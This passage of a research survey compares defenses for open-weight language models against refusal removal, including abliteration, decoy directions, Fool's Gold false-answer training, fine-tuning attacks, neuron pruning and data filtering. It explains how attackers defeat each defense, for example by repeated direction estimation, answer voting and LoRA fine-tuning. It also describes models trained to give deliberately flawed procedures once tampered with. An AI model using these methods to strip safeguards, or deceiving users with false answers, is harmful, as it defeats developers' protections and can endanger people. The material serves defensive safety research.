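*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tests a defense that hides the refusal signal. It edits the matrices that produce the signal so that they write small random patterns instead, then corrects the later matrices so that they still respond to those patterns with a refusal. On a score where higher means more refusal, the standard attack lowered an undefended Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7 and a defended one from 10.2 to 7.8, so the defense prevented a little under half of the damage. It prevented more on Gemma-2-9B,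 but the score after the attack was still negative, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56% to 34%. Truong points out that the defense is useless if the attacker can get the unedited checkpoint.

Hiding the refusal direction is difficult because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so its activations on the two have to differ somewhere. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested a defense that only rotates the refusal direction to a new position. After the standard attack, the model still answered 68% of harmful requests. The attacker estimates the direction from the published model, so moving it before publication doesn't hide it.

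### Honeypots and honeywords

A presentation at the RSA Conference describes decoys as a "time-honored counterintelligence tool". One computer version is the honeypot, a fake system or account that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Route Fifty's *'Honeywords' can dupe password thieves* (2013) explains that defenders use honeypot accounts to detect attacks and to lure attackers into an environment the defenders control.

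*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed putting decoys inside real accounts, because an attacker who can tell fake accounts from real ones will avoid the fakes. Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that are hard to reverse, but thieves who steal the file can often work out many of the passwords by guessing. Under the proposal, the file holds 20 hashes for each user, one for the real password and 19 for false ones called honeywords. A separate, well-protected server stores the position of the real one and raises an alarm if anyone logs in with a honeyword.

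A thief who reverses all 20 hashes still has at most a 5% chance of choosing the real password, provided the false ones are equally plausible. The secret number that identifies the real password has only 4.3 bits, far too few for an ordinary key, but enough here because a wrong guess can reveal the theft. If the thief could test all 20 passwords in private, the decoys would add almost no protection.

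Open-weight models have no equivalent of the alarm, because the attacker tests every attempt on a private copy. A decoy in the weights can therefore protect a model only if something else makes checking difficult.

Juels and Rivest also required that, if the secret leaks, security be no worse than it was before honeywords were introduced. A thief who learns the numbers on the separate server knows which hashes are real, so the honeywords no longer add protection. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) draws two general requirements from this tradition. Attackers must be unable to distinguish the decoy from the real thing using what they can observe, and the decoy must still have value after disclosure.

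### A planted signal at right angles to refusal

Muhamed and colleagues designed Decoy Direction Optimization to misdirect the standard attack. The developer takes over a few MLP neurons whose effect on the model is small. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this means one neuron in each of layers 6–14. Each neuron measures how strongly the current activation points along the refusal direction. If the measurement, a, is large and positive, the neuron adds a signal of size

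sβa²

in a decoy direction at right angles to refusal. The constants s and β set the strength. If a is negative, the neuron adds almost nothing.

Squaring makes the decoy much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. With the settings for Llama-3, a measurement of 2 produces a decoy signal of about 2.2, while a measurement of 10 produces about 60.

Suppose harmful prompts average 3 higher than harmless ones along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 30 along its own direction. Without the decoy, the attacker's estimate is (3, 0), and deleting that direction removes all the refusal signal. With the decoy, the estimate is (3, 30), which points almost entirely along the decoy direction. If a later layer then writes a fresh refusal signal of (3, 0), deleting the estimated direction removes only about 1% of that signal.

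Decoy directions chosen at random give little protection. With random directions at right angles to refusal, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues instead train the directions against a simulated attack and freeze the rest of the model's weights. The training rewards the model for giving the same output before and after the simulated attack, for refusing harmful prompts, and for leaving its answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

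A fourth part of the training pushes the first word of the reply toward a refusal. Without it, the model could satisfy the other goals by starting with "Sure" and switching to a refusal mid-sentence. The switch often fails because a model that has started to comply tends to continue, and attack success rises to 41.8%.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues proved a limit on how much of the refusal signal's direction the attacker can hit by mistake. The attacker collects differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts and deletes the k strongest directions in them. The overlap between the deleted directions and the refusal directions is a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they are all at right angles to each other, and 1 if the two sets have a direction in common. If the decoys are at exact right angles to refusal, then

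overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σₖ − ρ).

Here σₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy component, ρ is the strength of everything else in the attacker's data, and ρ_R is the part of ρ that lies in the refusal directions. The bound applies only if σₖ is larger than ρ. In the example above, the attacker deletes one direction, with σ₁ = 30 and ρ = ρ_R = 3. The bound is 3/27, or 0.11, and the true overlap is 0.10.

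The decoy has to be much stronger than everything else that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and there have to be at least as many strong decoys as directions the attacker deletes. The second condition is hard to meet. In the simplest version of the defense, the strongest decoy component measured 158.8 and the next only 0.17, so the bound covers only an attacker who deletes a single direction. Using neurons that respond to slightly different inputs creates more strong components, but with a fixed total strength B, the k-th strongest can be at most B/√k. If the developer in the example splits a strength of 30 equally among nine decoys, each has a strength of 10, and the bound rises from 0.11 to 0.43.

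Experiments showed the same trade-off. When the number of groups of decoy neurons increased from one to four, the success rate of an attack that deletes one direction rose from 10% to 27%, while an attack that deletes 16 directions became slightly less successful.

A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps refusing. An activation of (3, 30) points exactly along the attacker's estimate, so deleting that direction removes both numbers, including the whole refusal signal. Refusal survives only if other layers restore the signal or if individual prompts differ enough from the average. Muhamed and colleagues make an additional assumption to connect the bound to the rate of harmful answers, so the case for the defense rests mainly on measurements.

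### How long the misdirection lasts

On those measurements, the defense does very well against the standard attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys reduced attack success from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.3 points. The defense also kept attack success below 10% in five other model families. One training run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, though finding good settings takes several runs. The defenses in the comparison that fine-tune the model take 1 to 15 hours per run.

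More prompts didn't help the attacker, because they only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. Attack success stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024.

An attacker who knows about the decoy can delete the first direction, estimate another from what remains, and repeat. Muhamed and colleagues ran eight rounds of this attack against a version with eight groups of decoy neurons. They also tested an automated tool that searches 200 variations of a direct weight edit.

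| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No defense | Decoys | Trained defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 85.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% (Circuit Breakers) |
| Automated weight editing | 88.7% | 18.0% | 1.3% (RepBend) |
| Repeated re-estimation, worst of eight rounds | 73% | 65% | 58% (RepBend) |

The last row uses a single automated judge and the other two rows average three judges, so the 65% is best compared with the 73% beside it. According to that single judge, the same defended model answered none of the harmful requests after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Each round takes about two minutes, so the decoys delay this attacker by roughly ten minutes.

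The attacker also ends up with a worse model. On a ten-point scale of conversational quality, the defended model fell from 7.67 to 6.17 by the fifth round. Without a defense, an attacker reaches 73% in one round and loses only 0.4 points. The larger loss matters, though a model that scores 6.17 is still usable. RepBend, the best of the trained defenses in this test, did only a little better than the decoys, so repeated estimation is a problem for trained safeguards too.

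Deleting many directions at once works even better for the attacker. Against the simplest version of the decoys, deleting 32 directions raised attack success to 79%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues don't report how much this damaged the model's other abilities.

### Finding the planted neurons

The attacker could also try to find the decoy neurons and switch them off. The defender would then have to hide the decoy's location, which is the same problem as hiding the location of a safety edit.

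The developer chooses these neurons by a public rule, taking the ones with the weakest outputs, so their location is not random the way a key is. But in the Llama-3 version, the developer overwrites the chosen neurons, which strengthens their outputs, so weak outputs no longer distinguish them. Attacks that searched for weak outputs had a success rate of only 4–7%.

An attacker can search more effectively by looking for neurons that respond to the refusal direction, since every decoy neuron must respond to it. But the attacker's estimate of that direction is wrong, which makes decoys harder to distinguish from ordinary neurons. Muhamed and colleagues give figures for five edited layers in three other models. In one layer, ordinary neurons ranked above the decoy. In the other four layers, the decoy ranked first, by factors of between 1.04 and about 5. An attacker who suspected the right layers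 would therefore have had a short list of neurons to check.

On Llama-3, switching off the highest-ranked neurons and then running the standard attack raised success to at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The planted neurons in the tested models also have an unusual regularity in their input weights, which a developer could disguise but Muhamed and colleagues did not. A search for that regularity should find the neurons, and switching them off should remove the decoy, but this search did no better than the ranking. The paper doesn't explain this somewhat puzzling result, so the 17% is weak evidence that the neurons are hard to find.

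RepBend, which uses training, held the automated weight-editing tool to 1.3%, compared with 18% for the decoys. Muhamed and colleagues, who made the decoys, suggest this may be because training spreads refusal over many parameters, while "closed-form edits are easier to localize". Closed-form edits, like the decoys, are changes that the developer writes into chosen weights by formula. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. If this explanation is right, a developer who wants an edit to be hard to find has a reason to prefer ordinary training to a precise edit in a secret place.

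### Letting the attacker succeed

Russinovich's method, Fool's Gold, assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals. It trains the model to make serious mistakes in its answers to hazardous requests once the refusals are gone. Until the attacker alters it, the model should still refuse those requests and answer ordinary ones correctly.

This requires a behavior that appears only when someone alters the published model. Russinovich first tested whether training could produce such a behavior, using a harmless marker phrase instead of false answers. Russinovich trained two sets of models based on Qwen3-14B to begin their replies to certain prompts with the marker, one during a simulation of the standard attack and the other without it. Both sets also received the same training to keep refusing and to leave ordinary answers unchanged. The table gives the average probability that a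 reply to a new prompt began with the marker.

| How the model learned the marker | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| During a simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Normally | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The attack switched the behavior on in one case and off in the other, and all three repetitions gave the same pattern. The test used a new attack calculated from the finished model. This is strong evidence that training can tie a behavior to the altered state, although producing a fixed phrase is much easier than giving convincing false answers.

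For the real defense, the altered model writes its own decoy answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests. Each decoy keeps the topic, tone and format of the original answer but falsifies one critical element, such as a quantity or the order of two steps. The model first learns to produce these decoys under the simulated attack. In later rounds, Russinovich attacks the current model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to any that would work.

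An AI judge counted an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. In one example, which Russinovich chose because it was safe to print, the altered model answers a request for a bomb by recommending a plastic bottle full of water. Most of the decoys are subtler.

Russinovich tested eight models from five families, and seven met the criteria set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of answers to new hazardous requests were fatally flawed, 27–84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%, half the required minimum. The difference from the undefended model is more informative than the total, because some models give many flawed answers even without the defense. For example, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave flawed answers 73% of the time, but the undefended one did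 so 45% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the effect. A human expert reviewed a sample of the judgments and confirmed 86% of the answers marked as fatally flawed, but also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed. Adjusting for both kinds of error roughly halves the estimated gains, though they stay positive in every audited model that met the criteria.

The usual measures of attack success don't detect this defense. A classifier that checks only whether a model complied would rate the attack on a defended model as almost 100% successful. When Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, none lost credit under one well-known benchmark's scoring rules. An attacker who relies on similar signals would also see nothing wrong.

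The deception depends on how the attacker gets past the refusals. If an attacker uses prompts to get the published Qwen3-14B to answer, without changing its weights, about 19% of the answers are flawed, much the same as for the original model. Russinovich intended this, since decoys that appeared in the published model would change its ordinary behavior.

### Recovering the truth from many samples

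The altered model still contains correct information, and some of its answers are right. An attacker can ask the same question many times and take the most common value for each element of the procedure.

Whether this works depends on how the wrong values are distributed. Suppose a model gives the correct temperature in 40% of its answers and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten different temperatures. Each wrong temperature then appears about 6% of the time, and the correct one wins the vote. But if more than two-thirds of the wrong answers give the same temperature, that temperature wins instead. This is why Russinovich's decoys for a given request repeat the same false value.

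Combining 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 tested requests (8.3%) on the defended Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on the defended Qwen3.5-27B. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-27B, Russinovich claims only that individual answers are unreliable.

An attacker also has to decide which combined answers to trust. In a larger test of 74 requests on Qwen3-14B, the vote was decisive enough for the attacker to accept 15 procedures, but 10 of them contained a false critical element. On the undefended model, 98% of procedures accepted this way were correct. On Qwen3.5-27B, all 13 procedures the attacker accepted were correct, so the attacker could use the vote to identify correct answers on that model.

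Being able to check values helps an attacker a lot. An attacker who could verify every value that Qwen3-14B proposed, but not supply missing ones, would recover 41.7% of the procedures from 64 answers. The rest would remain out of reach partly because 20 of the 100 critical elements never appeared correctly in any of the 64 answers. An outside source can fill such gaps. Fine-tuning the altered model on another model's unverified answers reduced its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%.

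### What each defense loses when its method is public

With honeywords, a thief who has read the papers knows that 19 of the 20 passwords are false, but still doesn't know which. The protection holds because it depends on the secret number.

Knowing the method helps an attacker much more when the defense uses decoy directions. A decoy needs a strong signal to attract the attacker's estimate, so an attacker who expects one can assume that the first direction they find is false, remove it and search again. The 1.8% figure applies to attackers who stop after one attempt, either because they don't know about the decoy or because they don't bother to continue, and it rises to 65% for those who persist.

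An attacker who knows how Fool's Gold works knows that many of the answers are wrong, but not which ones. Russinovich looked for a single direction that an attacker could delete to switch off the false answers, and found none that worked much better than a random direction. However, knowing the method gives the attacker a reason to distrust the answers and to vote among several answers, check them or find another source.

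| Defense | What an attacker does after reading the paper | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywords | Guesses among 20 passwords | A 95% chance that the first guess sets off an alarm |
| Decoy directions | Estimates the refusal direction repeatedly | 65% attack success instead of 73%, and a somewhat worse model |
| Fool's Gold on Qwen3-14B | Combines 64 answers per request | A usable procedure for 8.3% of requests |
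| Fool's Gold on Qwen3.5-27B | Combines 64 answers per request | A usable procedure for 62.5% of requests |

A decoy offers more than obscurity only if it still works after attackers learn about it. A decoy that fools only people who haven't heard of it is another secret design, and it fails for the reasons that Kerckhoffs and Shannon gave. By this standard, most of the protection from decoy directions is obscurity, and the small remainder comes from extra work and lost quality for the attacker. Fool's Gold keeps a substantial part of its value after disclosure on some models and much less on others.

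Decoys differ from hidden edits in what happens after a wrong guess. An attacker who deletes the wrong direction finds out within minutes, because the model still refuses, but one who gets a false procedure may find out only after buying materials and trying it. Having a private copy of the weights doesn't spare the attacker that time and expense. Publicity might help the defense a little, since an attacker who has heard of Fool's Gold has reason to doubt the correct answers too. Decoys would have less of an advantage where answers are easy to test, as with computer code, and Russinovich's main experiments were all on chemical and biological hazards.

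Fool's Gold does less well on the other requirement, that attackers can't tell decoys from real answers. A detector that reads Qwen3-14B's activations, trained on answers already marked as flawed or sound, scored 0.969 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the undefended model, the score was at most 0.66, so the defense creates most of the detectable difference. Filtering with the detector discards seven of every eight answers and doesn't supply any missing values. Even when Russinovich combined filtering with voting, the attacker recovered complete procedures for at most 14% of requests.

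Both defenses also assume that the developer keeps the unedited checkpoint private. If it leaks, protection falls back to its level before the defense, as it does when a list of honeyword numbers leaks. But copies of the defended model stay in circulation, along with the false answers in the case of Fool's Gold.

### When a false answer is itself dangerous

A false chemical procedure might hurt people, unlike a honeyword that fools a thief. A procedure with a fatal flaw, in Russinovich's sense, doesn't achieve its stated purpose, but it can still cause a fire or release something toxic, which would put people nearby at risk along with the attacker.

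Russinovich had samples of the false answers checked to see whether they could make the procedure more hazardous. Of 1,408 decoys written for training, 8.8% might have done so, compared with 6.9% of the answers that defended models produced after an attack and 1.3% of the flawed answers that undefended models gave naturally. Russinovich screened out some dangerous examples while training one of the models but assessed most of the others only afterward, and says the study doesn't establish a way to make false answers reliably safe.

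Many people who download altered models also have no interest in weapons. They may want a model that refuses less often, and may not know that the developer trained the original to give false answers after tampering. The false answers spread beyond the intended subjects. On Qwen3-14B, they appeared in responses to other harmful requests for procedures. On gpt-oss-20b, even the published, unaltered model gave specific wrong values about five percentage points more often when asked about legitimate laboratory protocols. A developer would have to weigh these effects against the harm prevented, and both are hard to estimate.

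A developer can keep a safety edit secret without endangering anyone, but keeping Fool's Gold secret would put people who use altered copies of the model at risk. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says a release would need a warning that altered versions may confidently state falsehoods. Attackers would read the warning too, which is acceptable for a defense that keeps its value after disclosure. However, anyone who uploads an altered copy can leave the warning out.

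## Removing a safeguard without knowing where it is

The main objection to hidden safety edits is that attackers may not need to find them. The argument has two premises:

1. A secret protects a model only if every cheap attack depends on that secret.
2. Some cheap attacks on open-weight models work without any knowledge of where the safety edit is.

If both are true, hiding the location can't protect a model by itself. It could still be useful as part of a larger defense.

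### What the secret can add

Attackers choose their own methods, so a safeguard is only as strong as its resistance to the easiest attack. Suppose that removing a safeguard takes one minute of GPU time for someone who knows its location, 10,000 hours for someone who has to search for it, and two hours for someone who fine-tunes the model without looking for it. Hiding the location then raises the GPU time needed from one minute to two hours. Increasing the search time to a million hours would add no protection, because attackers would still fine-tune the model instead.

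The premise that every easy attack must depend on knowing the safeguard's location is slightly too strong, since some attackers don't know the easiest method. Someone who only knows how to look for safety neurons might give up. But fine-tuning is the standard way to customize a model, so few people who can search the weights would be unaware of it.

The example also shows how a developer could answer the objection. If fine-tuning took 5,000 hours, hiding the location could add up to 5,000 hours to an attack. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether attacks that ignore the location take only a few hours, which researchers can test.

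### Three ways to skip the search

Fine-tuning can cancel a safety edit's effect without locating the edit, because training can change any weights that affect the answer, not just the edited ones. Suppose a model refuses a request when its layers' contributions to a refusal score total more than zero. Without the safety edit, a harmful request scores −2. The hidden edit in layer 8 adds 5, so the total is 3 and the model refuses. Training can lower the total to −1 by subtracting 4 in layer 20, or a little in many layers, without the attacker ever learning that the edit is in layer 8.

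Fine-tuning can even remove the safeguard while leaving the edit intact. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. These matrices can cancel the edit's effect without changing any of the weights the developer edited.

Prompt attacks don't change any weights. People who run a model on their own machines control all the text it processes, including the opening words of its reply and the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions. Prompt attacks exploit weaknesses in the model's behavior, and these are the same wherever in the weights the developer made the edit.

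The attacker can also change the activations while the model is running, usually by deleting the refusal direction. Hiding which weights were edited doesn't mislead this attacker, because the attacker measures the edit's effect on the activations. Decoys can mislead an attacker who is estimating the refusal direction, at least for a few rounds.

Researchers used to think location mattered more. They often tested a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the model's behavior changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* argued that this test can mislead, because a successful edit doesn't show that the place was the best choice or that an edit elsewhere would have failed. Its results on rewriting facts supported this, as did Lee and colleagues' later results on making models forget them.

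The location of a change may still affect whether it lasts, as it did for some of the erasures by Boglioni and colleagues. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also confines its changes to selected components, and tests whether those changes survive attempts to reteach the model the facts. An attacker who removes refusals from a private copy doesn't need the removal to be that durable.

### How 21 models held up

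*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that attackers can remove a safeguard without knowing where it is. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or other attacks.

The researchers used nine kinds of tampering, none of which requires the attacker to know where a safeguard is. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate users who weaken the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and the last alters its internal representations while it runs.

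A grading model scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing it was. The researchers counted an attack only if the attacked model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, they could have mistaken a broken model for a dangerous one. The settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result, as an attacker with a private copy could.

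For every model, at least one attack produced an average harmfulness score above 0.74. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful data scored 0.82 on average across the models, and LoRA scored 0.81. The most effective attack, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, scored only slightly higher, at 0.84. Altering the internal representations had much less effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

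Larger size didn't protect the models either. In a smaller experiment, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others severely lowered the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, but the attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

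Some defenses worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might help people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. But an attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps, and the defended models still scored at least 0.82 after the full LoRA attack.

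TamperBench doesn't test hidden edits directly, because none of these safeguards relied on a secret location. But the attacks never used the safeguards' locations, so hiding them probably wouldn't have made the attacks less effective.

### Training a model to resist training

The remaining defense of the seven, TAR, was an early attempt to make fine-tuning itself require more compute. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) began with a model that already had a safeguard. They repeatedly simulated a fine-tuning attack on it, measured how well the safeguard worked afterward, and adjusted the original weights to improve that result. They also trained the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

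What they rewarded the model for in this training mattered a lot. When they rewarded it for making large errors on dangerous material after the simulated attack, its errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against as many as 28 attacks and reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They claimed in the preprint abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the safeguards survived "thousands of steps", but only "hundreds of steps" in the published version. Poorly tuned test attacks can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

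In TamperBench, the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Tamirisa and colleagues released had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it reduced average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

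### Attacks that need no training

Even a complete defense against fine-tuning would leave a model open to attacks through its prompts and activations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested both kinds of attack on three models. They were Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard. SafeLM had safety built into its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

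One kind of attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten opening for the model's reply, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's internal representations. Both substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, even though some of the safeguards were designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The researchers recommend testing prompts, representations and weights before releasing a model.

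A second ICML paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, found that similar attacks on defended models raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The low end of that range suggests some defenses still help. But these attacks need no gradient calculations and very little computing, so they probably take less work than any search for a hidden edit. The edit's secret location becomes the main obstacle only if the developer has already made it hard to attack the model through fine-tuning, prompts and changes to activations.

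### Leaving no small location to find

Some researchers have tried to make the location useless to an attacker by spreading the safeguard over so many neurons that disabling enough of them to remove it might also break the model. In ordinary models, refusal can depend on very few neurons. In one attack on more than 20 open-weight models, disabling under 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers produced an average attack success rate of 76.9%.

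Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, do this with distributed safety alignment (DSA). They first estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to refusals. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit of activation lowers the model's error in producing a refusal by 0.3, setting its activation to zero should raise the error by about 0.6.

They then train the model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones while keeping the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons switched off, along with a changing random 15% of the rest. The model has to learn to use other neurons to refuse, and the random switching discourages it from relying on a new small group. After training, they switch all the neurons back on. The training took about 15 minutes and updated 75% of the model's parameters.

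The study's main attack removes neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues also tried three attacks of other types. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests the model answered under each attack.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, DSA | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safety neurons | 279 | 9 | 176 | 7 |
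| Gradient-based attack | 238 | 9 | 305 | 15 |
| Pruning weights | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
| Deleting the refusal direction | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

DSA also withstood repeated removal. The researchers removed the neurons that contributed most to Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, then found the new top contributors and removed those too. The model still refused after two rounds, and each round brought a different set of neurons into use.

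The defense appears to reduce the models' usefulness only slightly. On tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness, the defended language models scored at least as high as the originals. Llama-3.2-3B with DSA answered only 92.5% of harmless prompts, which may mean that it refuses too often, but Xie and colleagues don't give the original model's rate.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from spreading the safeguard. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained without one or both kinds of neuron removal, the main attack succeeded on 21 to 38 requests, compared with 9 for full DSA and 279 originally. Ordinary safety training on the same data therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

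In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from switching neurons off. They disable selected safety neurons only while the model trains on harmful requests. On harmless requests, all neurons stay on, and training keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of the original. Most runs used 600 pairs of prompts and finished within an hour on one GPU.

The table compares how many of 313 attacks succeeded after different versions of this training.

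| Model | No neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off | Safety neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The two studies used different data and training settings, which may explain why switching neurons off mattered so much more here.

To make the test fair to the attacker, Ying and colleagues identified the safety neurons again in each defended model. Across ten models, the attack succeeded on 80 to 279 requests before the defense and on 1 to 44 after it. They then tested four newly trained models against a different attack, which removes neurons in five rounds. On one standard set of harmful requests, this attack succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with an average of about 96% for undefended models.

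They also removed increasing shares of the top-ranked neurons from a defended Llama-3.2-1B and had another model judge whether the answers were coherent.

| Share of neurons removed | Successful attacks out of 313 | Coherent answers out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 |

The model became incoherent before it became compliant. The 16 successes in the last row mean little, since none of the answers made sense.

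After Mask2Shield training, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 33% to 26% for Gemma-7B and from 90% to 88% for Phi-4, but rose for several Qwen models. Training the model to copy the original model's answers to harmless requests was essential. Without that part of the training, 27 to 73 of 100 answers to mathematics problems contained refusal phrases, compared with none under the full method.

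### How spreading differs from hiding

Hiding a safeguard protects it only while the attacker doesn't know where it is, but spreading it across many neurons is meant to work even if the attacker has a complete list of them. Developers can therefore publish the method and let other people attack it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and they have no key to protect or replace.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 30, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 100. If ten neurons contribute 10 each, an attacker can stop the refusal by disabling eight of them. If 10,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each, the attacker has to disable more than 7,000, which would probably damage the model's other abilities.

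But the neurons may all add to the signal in the same direction. An attacker who deletes that direction removes the whole signal of 100, however many neurons produced it. This probably explains the most important weakness in Xie and colleagues' results, which is that deleting the refusal direction still worked on 289 of 313 requests (92%) for Qwen2.5-7B with DSA. On Llama-3.2-3B with DSA, the same attack worked on only 17 requests, down from 133 for the original model. DSA can evidently change more than the number of neurons involved, but it doesn't do so reliably.

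Neither study reports a test against fine-tuning, and Ying and colleagues say their results don't establish robustness to retraining or unrestricted changes to the weights. Spreading a safeguard over many neurons doesn't obviously make it harder to train away, since training can adjust all of them together. For now, the studies provide good evidence that these methods work against attackers who remove neurons, but only weak evidence that they work against other attackers.

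### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The attacker then has no safety edit to find or undo, and has to supply the missing material. This works only for harms that require specialist knowledge, so it wouldn't prevent a model from writing a threatening letter.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of all documents. A more selective version also used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated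 abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous material.

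Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it. The weakness could still matter if an attacker has a large collection of documents and needs help understanding them.

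Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using these passages. But every defense failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passages. Training models on false documents about the missing subjects gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions.

Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Collecting that text may be the harder part, especially if little of it is public.

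Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost abilities. This cost $47–79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

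Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make filtered knowledge harder to add back, using medicine as a harmless test topic. They filter medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they use some of those documents for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used for pretraining.

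## Lasting cost and temporary delay

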